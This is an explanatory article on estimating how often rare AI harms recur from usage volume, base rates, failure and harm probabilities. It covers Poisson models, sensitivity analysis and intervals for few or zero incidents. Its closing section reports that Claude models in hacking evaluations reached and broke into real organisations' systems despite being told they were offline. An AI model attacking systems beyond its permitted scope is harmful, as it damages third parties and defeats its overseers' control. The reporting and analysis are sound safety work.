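# How estimates of rare AI harms depend on base rates and usage volume

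## What a recurrence estimate is and how it is calculated

A recurrence estimate is the expected frequency of a rare harmful event resulting from the use of an AI system, such as once every three years. The event must be definite enough to count, such as a death after a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, or a break-in at a hospital's network that the intruder planned with a chatbot's help. If such events are common, an analyst can count them and divide by the length of the period observed. Rare events may not have been recorded at all, so the analyst breaks the event into steps, estimates a number for each step and multiplies the numbers together.

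Statisticians have long studied rare events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) lists airline accidents, the prevalence of rare diseases and faults in mass-produced goods among the familiar cases. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are used so heavily that, the paper argues, behaviour developers never saw before release is likely to become prominent afterwards. ChatGPT handled a billion queries a day in December 2024 and more than 2.5 billion a day in 2025, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. At the 2025 rate, something that happens once in a billion queries would happen two or three times a day.

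### The product

An *interaction* is the unit in which the analyst counts use. It may be a single message, a whole conversation, or an agent run (a task that an AI system carries out by itself over many steps). Any of these works if the analyst states the choice and uses it consistently. *Usage volume*, V, is the number of interactions per unit of time.

Three probabilities then describe the path from an interaction to the harm. The *base rate*, b, is the probability that an interaction contains a risky request or situation. The *failure probability*, f, is the probability that the system responds harmfully, given a risky request. The *harm probability*, h, is the probability that a harmful response leads to the harmful event in the world.

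The probability that an interaction is risky, gets a harmful response and leads to actual harm is b × f × h. The rates can be multiplied because f and h are conditional probabilities, with f applying only to risky interactions and h only to harmful responses. So f has to be an average over the risky requests people actually send, which may differ considerably from those in a test set. The calculation also leaves out other routes to the same harm, such as someone misusing a harmless-looking answer.

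Adding up this chance over all the interactions in a unit of time gives the *event rate*, λ (the Greek letter lambda), which is the expected number of harmful events per unit of time:

λ = V × b × f × h

The addition is safe even if the interactions influence one another, because expected values add up whether or not events are independent. The *recurrence interval*, T, is the average time between events when the rate is constant:

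T = 1/λ

A hypothetical chat service illustrates the scale of the numbers involved. Its volume is close to ChatGPT's at the end of 2024, and the three probabilities are round numbers made up for the example.

| Quantity | Value | What remains per day |
|---|---|---|
| Usage volume, V | 1 billion messages a day | 1,000,000,000 messages |
| Base rate, b | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 risky requests |
| Failure probability, f | 1 in 1,000 | 10 harmful responses |
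| Harm probability, h | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 harmful events |

The event rate is 0.001 a day, so the recurrence interval is 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months. Each message has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending in the harmful event.

The same figures show how a failure can escape testing. Suppose the developer tests the system before release on a million messages typical of the later traffic. The expected number of harmful responses in that test is 0.01, so there is a 99% chance that the developer sees none, even though the system will produce ten a day after release.

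### From a rate to a probability

The event rate is an average, so to calculate the chance of at least one event this year, the analyst also needs an assumption about how events are distributed over time. The simplest is the Poisson model, in which events occur independently and at a constant rate.

The formula follows in a few steps. Over a time t there are V × t interactions, each with the same small probability p = b × f × h of ending in the event. If they are independent, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − p) multiplied by itself V × t times. For a very small p this is almost exactly exp(−p × V × t), where exp(x) stands for the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Since p × V is λ, the chance of no event is exp(−λt), and the chance of at least one is

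1 − exp(−λt)

For the chat service over a year, λt is 0.001 × 365 = 0.365. The chance of no event in that year is exp(−0.365), or 69%, so the chance of at least one is 31%. Under the model, the chance of exactly k events is exp(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!. The chance of exactly one event is therefore 25%, and the chance of two or more is 5%. These add to 30% rather than 31% because of rounding.

The formula for T follows from the same model. The chance that the wait for the next event lasts longer than t is exp(−λt), and the area under that curve is the average wait, 1/λ. The average remaining wait doesn't depend on how much time has already passed without an event. If T is 1,000 days, it is still 1,000 days after 900 days without an event.

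Both assumptions are convenient but can fail. The rate changes as usage grows, and one newly found weakness can cause several events together. Hydrologists also deal with changing rates. In *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, the US Geological Survey (USGS) warns that land development, new reservoirs and long-term climate patterns can all change the size of a hundred-year flood.

### Expected count, chance of at least one event, and recurrence interval

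People often treat these three quantities as interchangeable. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a study of how often models answer a given request harmfully, shows how easy it is to confuse them. It describes a model that receives a million queries a day, each with at least a one in a million probability of a harmful output, and concludes that the model would produce at least one harmful output a day on average.

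This is right about the expected count, since a million times one in a million is 1. But the accompanying formula, 1 − (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the probability and n is the number of queries, gives the chance of at least one harmful output in a day. If the probability is exactly one in a million and the queries are independent, that chance is 63%. There would be no harmful output on 37% of days, exactly one on another 37%, and two or more on the remaining 26%, for an average of one a day.

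Angell and colleagues approximate the chance of at least one event, 1 − (1 − ε)^n, by the expected count, nε. The approximation is accurate when nε is far below 1. At an expected count of 0.01, the chance is 0.00995, a negligible difference. At 0.365, the chat service's figure for a year, the chance is 0.31. At 1 it is 0.63, and above 1 the expected count cannot be a probability. Confusing the two does not affect their argument, which depends only on rare failures occurring daily at high volume. It would matter in a recurrence estimate, where the number itself is the result.

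Flood engineers have a conversion table for this. All the rows below except the one on the chat service come from Australian Rainfall and Runoff's *New ARR Probability Terminology*, a note on the wording of Australia's national flood guideline.

| Expected events a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.17 years |
| 4 | 98.17% | 0.25 years |
| 1 | 63.21% | 1 year |
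| 0.5 | 39.35% | 2 years |
| 0.365 (the chat service) | 30.6% | 2.7 years |
| 0.2 | 18.13% | 5 years |
| 0.01 | 1.00% | 100 years |

At the bottom of the table, the annual chance is one divided by the interval. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *Glossary* treats this as a very close approximation for intervals above ten years. It fails for shorter intervals, and official sources differ on these. The Bureau pairs a two-year interval with an annual chance of 39%, while USGS's *Floods* pairs it with 50%, because they define the interval differently. The Bureau defines it as the average gap between events. USGS uses the highest flow of each year and divides one by the chance that a year has at least one such flood, so two floods in the same year count once. The chat service's interval is 2.7 years by the Bureau's definition, which is also the definition of T, and would be 3.3 years by the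 USGS method.

"Once in 1,000 days" describes the average gap between events, not a timetable. USGS cites the Embarras River in Illinois, where the gaps between "ten-year floods" over 98 years ranged from 4 to 28 years and averaged about ten. Under the Poisson model, the chat service's events would be no more regular. Half of the gaps would be shorter than 693 days, because a few very long gaps pull the average up. One gap in twenty would be shorter than 52 days, and another one in twenty would be longer than eight years. The chance of at least one event within the 1,000 days is 63%, so more than a third of such periods would pass without any.

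Because of these misreadings, several bodies have moved away from recurrence intervals. Australian Rainfall and Runoff discourages them, partly because they confuse the public about rare events, and USGS encourages the annual chance instead. In the standard USGS illustration, a house on land with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, which the term "hundred-year flood" does not suggest. The annual chance has critics too. *Redefining Terminology of Flood Exceedance Probabilities by Basic Counting* (2016), a technical note in a hydrology journal, proposes the number of events expected in 1,000 years as less ambiguous than either measure.

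The expected count seems to be the best quantity to calculate with for AI harms. The annual chance changes little once events are frequent. An increase from four events a year to six means 50% more harms but raises the chance only from 98.17% to 99.75%. Expected counts can also be added. Five services like the invented one would together produce 1.8 events a year, which gives an interval of 200 days and, if the services fail independently, an annual chance of 84%. Adding their five annual chances of 31% would give 155%, which is impossible for a probability.

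### Naming the event, the unit and the period

A forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain may mean that it rained on 40% of similar days, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case rain before midnight is almost certain. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) uses this ambiguity to examine the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets heavier duties for AI systems that pose greater risks. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but does not specify which event the probability refers to. The probability that a single interaction causes harm is usually low, but the probability that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it builds up over all users and twelve months.

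The chat service makes the gap plain. All of the following describe the same system at the same moment:

- For one message, the chance of the harmful event is one in a trillion.
- For one user over a year it is about one in 770 million. This assumes 25 messages a week, roughly the average that follows from the figures in UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article that gives over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025.
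- For the whole service it is 0.1% over a day, 31% over a year and 97% over ten years.

A company can choose from that list to serve its own interests. Under Article 6(3) of the Act, the provider of a system in one of the law's critical areas can keep it out of the high-risk class by judging that it poses no significant risk. Providers make much of this assessment themselves, so they may choose the interpretation of probability that suits them, a danger Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking." Someone who wants a product to look dangerous can also abuse the choice by picking a long period, since almost any widely used product will eventually harm somebody. The figure for one message is accurate and is the right one for a person deciding whether to send that message, but an authority responsible for the whole population should not rely on it.

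Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations. In the Poisson model this takes almost no extra work, because every figure in the list can be calculated from b × f × h and a number of messages. A reader who has only the per-message figure needs to know V to convert it into any of the others.

The definition of the event needs the same care, and it mostly affects h. "A user comes to physical harm" and "at least ten people die" may begin with the same harmful response, but h could be thousands of times smaller for the second. A recurrence estimate also covers only the probability half of the Act's definition, so severity has to be estimated separately.

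Changing the unit from messages to users can raise the base rate several-fold, even if users behave the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of the users active in a given week, but in only 0.01% of messages. A user is counted after one such message, no matter how many other messages they send. An analyst who multiplied a billion messages a day by the rate for users would get 700,000 risky messages a day instead of 100,000, and a recurrence interval one-seventh of the correct length.

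The definition of a harm can change along with the unit used to count it. OpenAI reported signs of suicide risk in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, but the figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Because the threefold difference reflects changes in both unit and definition, it can't be used to convert one base rate into the other.

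## How to tell which input dominates the estimate

In λ = V × b × f × h, the same percentage change in any of the four inputs has the same effect on the result. If the usage volume, base rate, failure probability or harm probability turns out to be twice as high as the analyst thought, the event rate doubles and the recurrence interval halves. For the chat service, any one of these errors would shorten the interval from 1,000 days to 500.

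*Elasticity* measures this leverage. It is the percentage change in the result for a one per cent change in one input. For the base rate it is

(∂λ/∂b) × (b/λ) = (V × f × h) × b / (V × b × f × h) = 1

where ∂λ/∂b is the slope of λ as b changes and the other inputs stay fixed. The other three inputs also have an elasticity of 1. For T the figure is −1, because a higher rate means a shorter interval.

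Elasticity is therefore the same for every input of a pure product, but the inputs differ in how uncertain they are. A company can count last month's messages almost exactly, though its growth forecasts are less certain. But it may have little more than a guess at how often a dangerous answer leads to a death.

Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, a textbook, make the same point with an artificial model. It multiplies each of four inputs by 2 and adds the results, so a small change in any input has the same effect. But the standard deviations of the inputs (their typical distance from the average) are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the inputs account for 3%, 13%, 30% and 53% of the variance of the result. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. A recurrence estimate has the same structure on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a product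 is the sum of the logarithms:

ln λ = ln V + ln b + ln f + ln h

### Changing one input at a time

The *uncertainty factor*, k, measures how uncertain the analyst is about an input. There is a 90% probability that the true value lies between the median divided by k and the median times k. The median is the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose the figures for the chat service are medians, with made-up uncertainty factors of 1.5 for V, 10 for b, 5 for f and 30 for h.

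The simplest test moves one input to each end of its range while the others stay at their medians.

| Input | Uncertainty factor | T with the input at its highest | T with the input at its lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm probability, h | 30 | 33 days | 82 years |
| Base rate, b | 10 | 100 days | 27 years |
| Failure probability, f | 5 | 200 days | 14 years |
| Usage volume, V | 1.5 | 667 days | 4 years |

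A *tornado diagram* shows these ranges as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top, so the chart narrows downwards like a tornado. For a recurrence interval, the axis should be logarithmic, because on a linear axis long enough to show 82 years, the difference between 33 days and 1,000 days would be barely visible. That difference may matter most to a regulator.

The ranges also have to cover the same probability for every input. If the analyst instead moves every input up and down by 50%, all four bars have the same length and the chart shows only that the elasticities are equal. If one input gets a 50% probability interval and another a 99% interval, the bars may be in the wrong order.

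Statisticians have criticised one-at-a-time analysis for decades, and *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against it. If the possible values of three inputs form a cube, moving one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme. The tested points all lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere takes up about half the cube's volume. The equivalent sphere fills 31% of the space with four inputs and only 0.25% with ten.

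The practice is still common. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and found that 42% failed to explore the space of possible inputs properly. They accept one-at-a-time analysis only for a model proven linear. A pure product is linear on a logarithmic scale, so the tornado diagram for the chat service ranks the inputs correctly.

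A small addition to the model can make a one-at-a-time ranking misleading. Suppose the developer's staff can intercept up to 200 harmful responses a day before anyone acts on them. The service produces 10 a day. Moving a single input to the top of its range would raise that to 100 for b, 50 for f or 15 for V, and the staff would still stop them all. A one-at-a-time analysis would therefore show no effect from any input. But with both b and f at the top, the service would produce 500 harmful responses a day and 300 would get through. If the inputs are independent and follow the log-normal distribution described below, the chance that the daily total exceeds 200 is about 4%.

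### Combining the uncertainties

The bars of a tornado diagram don't give the range of the whole estimate. The longest bar for the chat service corresponds to a factor of 30, which is too small because the other inputs are also uncertain. Multiplying the four factors gives 2,250, which is far too large. Reaching either end of that range would require all four inputs to be extreme in the same direction, and the chance that four independent inputs are all in their top 5% is one in 160,000.

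To find the overall range with *Monte Carlo simulation*, the analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws a random value from each, multiplies the four values and records the result. After many thousands of repetitions, the middle 90% of the results gives the range. A formula this short takes little computing time. Saltelli and colleagues note in the *Primer* that choosing the distributions is usually the most expensive part of such an analysis, especially when it relies on formal interviews with experts.

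The chat service doesn't even need a simulation if its inputs are independent and log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The variances of the logarithms then add up. The standard deviation of each logarithm is ln k / 1.645, because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its middle. The 1.645 cancels when the analyst combines the factors:

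(ln k)² = (ln 1.5)² + (ln 10)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 30)² = 0.16 + 5.30 + 2.59 + 11.57 = 19.62

The square root is 4.43, and exp(4.43) is about 84. With 90% probability, then, the recurrence interval lies between 12 days and 230 years.

Simulation can also show how an extreme result arises. Saltelli and colleagues' *Primer* describes *Monte Carlo filtering*, in which the analyst compares the inputs of the runs that cross some threshold with those of the remaining runs. For the chat service, the most likely way to get a 12-day interval is for h to be 14 times its median, b 3.3 times, f 1.8 times and V only 4% above. None of these values is at the edge of its range, so no bar of the tornado diagram includes this case.

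### Variance shares and Sobol' indices

An input's *variance share* is its fraction of the total variance, measured here on the logarithmic scale. The harm probability's share is 11.57 / 19.62, or 59%.

| Input | Variance share | Combined uncertainty factor if this input were known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Usage volume, V | 1% | 82 |
| Base rate, b | 27% | 44 |
| Failure probability, f | 13% | 62 |
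| Harm probability, h | 59% | 17 |

The variance shares differ more than the bars of the tornado diagram do because the logarithms are squared. The bar for h is about one and a half times as long as the bar for b, but its share is more than twice as large. Perfect knowledge of V would reduce the combined factor only from 84 to 82, so the analyst can fix V at its best estimate.

These shares are only as reliable as the uncertainty factors used to calculate them. If the factor for h were 10 instead of 30, h and b would each account for 40% and neither would dominate. The *Primer* warns that a sensitivity analysis is of little help if the range given to an input is badly wrong. The shares also exclude anything the analyst didn't vary, such as the decision to model only one route to harm.

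For models that are not simple products, the standard tools are *Sobol' indices*, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol'. Saltelli and colleagues credit the basic index to his work of 1993, though they add that the statistician Karl Pearson proposed the same measure in 1905. For a result Y and an input Xᵢ, the *first-order index* is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average of Y when Xᵢ is fixed and the other inputs vary. The *Primer* explains the formula with a scatterplot of Y against Xᵢ, divided into thin vertical slices. If the average of Y differs greatly from slice to slice, the input is important. The index is also the fraction by which the variance of Y would fall, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of Xᵢ.

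An input may matter only in combination with others, as b and f do in the example with the interception team. The *total index* includes such interactions:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

This is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except Xᵢ. (The subscript distinguishes Tᵢ from the recurrence interval, T.) An independent input with a total index of zero has no effect anywhere in its range, but one with a first-order index of zero may still have an effect. According to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), a common way to calculate both indices for all inputs takes N × (p + 2) runs of the model, where N is the sample size and p is the number of inputs. Four inputs and a sample of 10,000 would need 60,000 runs.

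On the logarithmic scale, the first-order and total indices of each input of the chat service both equal its variance share, but the indices for λ itself, in events per day, are quite different.

| Input | First-order index of λ | Total index of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Usage volume, V | below 0.01% | 6% |
| Base rate, b | 0.4% | 86% |
| Failure probability, f | 0.1% | 62% |
| Harm probability, h | 5% | 99% |

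The first-order indices sum to less than 6% of the variance, and interactions account for the rest. A high h adds few events when risky requests are rare, but many when b and f are also high. An analyst who looks only at the first-order column might wrongly conclude that no input matters much. For a pure product, shares on the logarithmic scale are easier to interpret and match how people usually discuss such estimates, in factors of two or ten.

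### The mean rate and the median rate

With an uncertainty factor of 84, the average of the possible event rates is far above the median. For a log-normal quantity,

mean / median = exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. For the chat service σ is 4.43 / 1.645, or 2.69, and the mean rate is about 38 times the median rate. A rate 84 times the median raises the average far more than a rate 84 times smaller lowers it, since a rate can't fall below zero.

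The median interval between events is 1,000 days. The mean rate is 0.038 events a day, and its inverse is 27 days. But the mean of the possible intervals is 103 years, 38 times the median, because a few very low rates produce very long intervals. All three intervals come from the same inputs but measure different things.

| Question | Quantity | Value for the chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Which interval is the truth equally likely to exceed or fall short of? | Median of T | 1,000 days |
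| How many events should a planner expect this year? | Mean of λ over a year | 13.7, or one every 27 days |
| How likely is at least one event this year? | Mean of 1 − exp(−λt) | 44% |
| How long is the wait for the next event, on average? | Mean of T | 103 years |

The 44% accounts for uncertainty about the rate. Using the median rate alone gives 31%. Putting the mean count of 13.7 into the Poisson formula gives near certainty, which is wrong because the mean is that high only because of a few very high possible rates. The true rate has only a 9% chance of being above the mean rate.

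The mean rate is the right figure for decisions about total harm, because expected harm depends on the mean if harm is proportional to the number of events. Unlike medians, means can also be added across services. In a similar setting, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies many of its acceptance guidelines to the mean of the uncertainty distribution. One such guideline, described in NRC (1997), is a frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for accidents that damage a reactor's core. An AI regulator that took the same approach would judge the chat service on its mean rate of one event every 27 days.

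The mean is also the least stable of these figures. About 85% of it comes from the highest 5% of possible rates, where the analyst has the least evidence. Ruling out the top 1% of rates would lower the mean from 38 times the old median to about 14 times, but would hardly change the median. The mean is also less stable in simulation. With 10,000 runs, the typical sampling error is about 3% for the median but 38% for the mean. A report that gives a mean rate should therefore also give the median and the range.

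### When the chance of an event stops responding

Because the chance of at least one event barely rises once events are frequent, the inputs can seem to lose their influence on it. For an expected count of m, the elasticity of this chance is its slope, exp(−m), times m, divided by the chance itself:

m × exp(−m) / (1 − exp(−m)) = m / (exp(m) − 1)

Since m is proportional to V, b, f and h, the chance has this same elasticity with respect to each of them. The elasticity is close to 1 when m is small, 0.58 when m is 1 and only 0.03 when m is 5, where the chance is *saturated*.

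At the median rate, the chat service's chance of at least one event has an elasticity of 0.83 over one year and 0.10 over ten. A company that reported only the ten-year chance could truthfully write that halving its failure probability would make little difference to that chance. The halving would still prevent half of the expected events, because the elasticity of the expected count stays at 1.

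### Correlated inputs

The calculations so far assume that the inputs are independent, but the base rate (b) and the harm probability (h) may well be connected. If risky requests are more common than expected, many of the additional ones may come from curious people who would never act on the answer, so a higher b would go with a lower h. An increase in determined misuse would instead raise both.

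Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give exact formulas for a sum of normally distributed inputs. These also work for a product of log-normal inputs, after taking logarithms. If the logarithms of b and h have a correlation of ρ, the combined factor becomes

(ln k)² = 19.62 + 2 × ρ × ln 10 × ln 30

A correlation of 0.5 raises the combined factor from 84 to 189, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 31.

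Correlation also means that Sobol' indices can't be read as shares of the variance. With ρ = 0.5, the first-order indices on the logarithmic scale are 58% for b and 75% for h, which add up to more than 100%. This happens because learning b also reveals something about h, so both indices include the variance they have in common. The total indices add up to less than 100%. They are 14% for b and 32% for h, and the sum is only 56% even with V and f included.

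Iooss and Prieur recommend *Shapley effects*, which come from a game theory method for dividing a joint gain among partners. An input's Shapley effect is the share of the variance it explains, averaged over every order in which the analyst could learn the inputs. For example, b explains 58% of the variance if the analyst learns it before h, and the 14% that remains after h if the analyst learns h first, so its Shapley effect is 36%. Shapley effects always add up to 100%, and *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) points out that they are never negative, unlike some alternatives.

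| | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% range of T | 32 days to 85 years | 12 days to 230 years | 5 days to 517 years |
| Mean rate / median rate | 9 | 38 | 160 |
| Shapley effect of V | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Shapley effect of b | 18% | 27% | 36% |
| Shapley effect of f | 22% | 13% | 9% |
| Shapley effect of h | 58% | 59% | 54% |

The harm probability ranks first in every column, so that conclusion seems fairly robust. The order of b and f is not robust, and the mean rate changes by a factor of 18 between the outer columns. An analyst who doesn't know how the inputs are correlated should be much more confident about which input ranks first than about the mean.

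A less obvious form of correlation arises when analysts estimate several inputs from the same data. NRC calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and its guidance requires analysts to account for it when the effect is significant. Suppose a chatbot has two filters of the same design, with the same unknown miss rate and an uncertainty factor of 5. If the miss rate is higher than expected, it is higher for both filters. Even if the filters fail independently at any given miss rate, the mean probability that both miss is 2.6 times what the analyst would get by treating the two uncertainties as unrelated.

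In the *Primer*, Saltelli and colleagues advise writing such dependencies into the model where possible. For the chat service, the analyst could estimate a separate base rate and harm probability for curious users and for determined users, then add the two event rates. The model would then be a sum of products, so the simple variance shares would no longer apply and the analyst would need Sobol' indices or Shapley effects.

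### What to study and what to change

The input that dominates the uncertainty is the best candidate for further research if all the inputs cost the same to study. The *Primer* states this assumption explicitly in what it calls factor prioritisation. For the chat service, a study that cut the uncertainty factor of h from 30 to 3 would reduce the combined factor from 84 to 21. If such a study is impossible or would take years, a cheap measurement of b may be the better choice, since knowing b exactly would reduce the combined factor to 44.

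Research on h would not prevent any harm by itself. It might show that the rate is higher or lower than estimated, but the mean rate averaged over the possible findings would stay at 13.7 events a year. A new safeguard that cut f to a fifth of its current value would lower the mean to 2.7 events a year and lengthen the median interval to 5,000 days. The combined uncertainty factor would still be 84, assuming the size of the improvement is known.

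The failure probability accounts for only 13% of the variance, but the developer can change it directly by retraining the model or adding a filter. The harm probability accounts for 59% and depends largely on people and circumstances outside the company. Reducing V can also be effective, even though V accounts for only 1%. Closing a risky feature to half of its users would roughly halve the expected harm from it, if the remaining users are no more dangerous than the ones who lost access.

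## Estimating a rate from few incidents or none

The uncertainty factors in the chat service example were invented. For a real system, the evidence for a probability is often a count of events over some *exposure*, the amount of use that the count covers. Dividing the events by the exposure gives an estimate of the rate, but when there are only a few events, chance has a large effect on the estimate. A system that caused three events in 100,000 agent runs might easily have caused one or six.

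### Exact intervals

Suppose that the count follows the Poisson model, with some unknown expected count m. An *exact Poisson interval* contains every value of m that is reasonably compatible with the count. To find the upper end of a 95% interval after three events, the analyst raises m until the chance of seeing three or fewer falls to 2.5%:

exp(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025

When three incidents have been observed, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.62 to 8.77. An expected number of 0.62 gives a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more incidents, and 8.77 gives a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. Dividing both ends by the exposure converts them into rates. The 95% means that if analysts use this method many times, at least 95% of their intervals will contain the true value.

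| Events seen | 95% interval for the expected count | Upper end / lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | none |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 1.5 |

The relative uncertainty in an estimated rate depends only on the number of events. Three events in a thousand runs and three in a billion both leave the rate uncertain by a factor of roughly 3.

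The *exact binomial interval*, or Clopper–Pearson interval, applies the same reasoning to a fixed number of trials, each of which either produces the event or doesn't. It differs meaningfully from the Poisson interval only when events are common. For three events in ten trials, the binomial interval for the probability runs from 7% to 65%, and the Poisson interval from 6% to 88%. For three events in 100,000 trials, the two are practically identical.

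### When nothing has happened

After zero events the lower end of the interval is zero, so analysts usually want only an upper bound. The chance of no events in n independent trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: no events in n trials gives a 95% upper bound near 3/n. (The table has 3.7 for zero events because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end.)

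A bound is not a best estimate, however, and dividing zero by the exposure gives a rate of zero, which is hardly credible for a system that can fail. Bayesian statistics offers a way out. The analyst describes what they believe about the rate before seeing the data with a *prior distribution*, then updates it to a *posterior distribution*. For a Poisson count the convenient choice is a *Gamma distribution*, which has two parameters, α and β. They work like an earlier record of α events in β trials. After k events in n new trials, the posterior is another Gamma distribution, with parameters α + k and β + n, and its mean is

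(α + k) / (β + n)

With no new events and no earlier record (β = 0), the mean is α/n, and the analyst has to choose α. Setting α to 1 treats all rates as equally likely beforehand and gives 1/n. Setting it to 0.5 gives 0.5/n and is called the *Jeffreys prior*, whose form does not depend on the scale used to express the rate.

The chat service shows how much the convention matters. Its developer tested a million typical messages and saw no harmful responses.

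| Convention | Rate per message | Harmful responses a day | Interval between harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, α = 0.5 | 0.5 in a million | 500 | 20 days |
| Posterior mean, α = 1 | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 10 days |
| Rule of three | 3 in a million | 3,000 | 3.3 days |
| True value in the example | 0.01 in a million | 10 | 1,000 days |

The same test with no incidents supports three estimates that differ by up to a factor of six. All three are far too high here, because a million messages is a tiny sample for a rate of one in 100 million. If an analyst also had to estimate a second input from a zero count, the choice of convention could change the product of the two inputs by a factor of 36. With α = 1, the posterior's 95% upper bound is also 3/n, but with α = 0.5 it is only 1.9/n. An analyst who reports a rate after zero events should therefore give n and the convention,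 so that readers can convert the figure.

A developer usually knows something about the rate before the test. Suppose the service's previous model gave 20 harmful responses in a billion messages. Setting α = 20 and β = 1 billion gives a mean of 2 in 100 million, with a 90% range from 1.3 to 2.8. But the new model may behave differently, so the developer might divide both parameters by ten. This keeps the mean and widens the range to between 0.36 and 4.7 in 100 million, which now includes the true rate. Adding the million clean test messages lowers the mean by only 1%. The decision to divide by ten is a judgement, and it changes the range much more than the test does.

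### Anthropic's count of break-ins

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have got online. The reviewers found three incidents, involving six runs.

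| Unit of the count | Rate per run reviewed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| 6 runs | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 |

The interval for six runs is narrower, but it is not trustworthy. Four of those runs attacked the same organisation because the fictional target of their exercise shared its name with a real web domain. The Poisson formula counts these four runs as independent, so it understates the uncertainty. Three is the safer count, though even those three incidents had a common cause, since they all happened in environments run by one outside partner, Irregular, with the same kind of misconfiguration.

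The common cause also changes which runs belong in the denominator. A model in a properly sealed environment couldn't have attacked a real company, however it behaved. To estimate how often a model attacks real systems when it has been wrongly told it is offline, an analyst would have to divide by the number of runs that had a live connection. Anthropic's July post does not give that number. If it were 1% of the runs reviewed, the three incidents would mean a rate of 1 in 470.

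Neither figure is a good estimate of the rate in ordinary use, where almost every input is different. Few users instruct a model to break into a network, so the base rate is much lower. The test models also ran without the misuse filters and monitoring used with released models, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Applying the rate of 1 in 47,000 to a service with a million agent runs a day would predict 21 break-ins a day, but that rate comes from a test with a faulty set-up and an instruction to attack.

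A second review raised both the number of known incidents and the number of transcripts searched. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, the first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and logs of subagents (helper models that carry out parts of a task). An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

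Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of 1 in 120 million. The number of known incidents had risen by a third, but the calculated rate was about 2,600 times lower because most of the added transcripts came from settings where an attack like this was much less likely or impossible. Neither denominator is the number of opportunities for this kind of break-in.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is weak evidence that it worked. If the search finds each incident with probability d, the chance of finding all four is d⁴, which is 5% when d is 0.47. The result is therefore compatible with a search that misses half of all incidents. The test was also easy, because the people who designed the search already knew what those four incidents looked like. The total excludes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of a Claude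 model. The count may change again, because Anthropic has hired METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate for an initial eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

### Why testing alone cannot establish a very low rate

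By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3N trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in N trials. This quickly becomes impractical for the rates that matter in heavily used systems.

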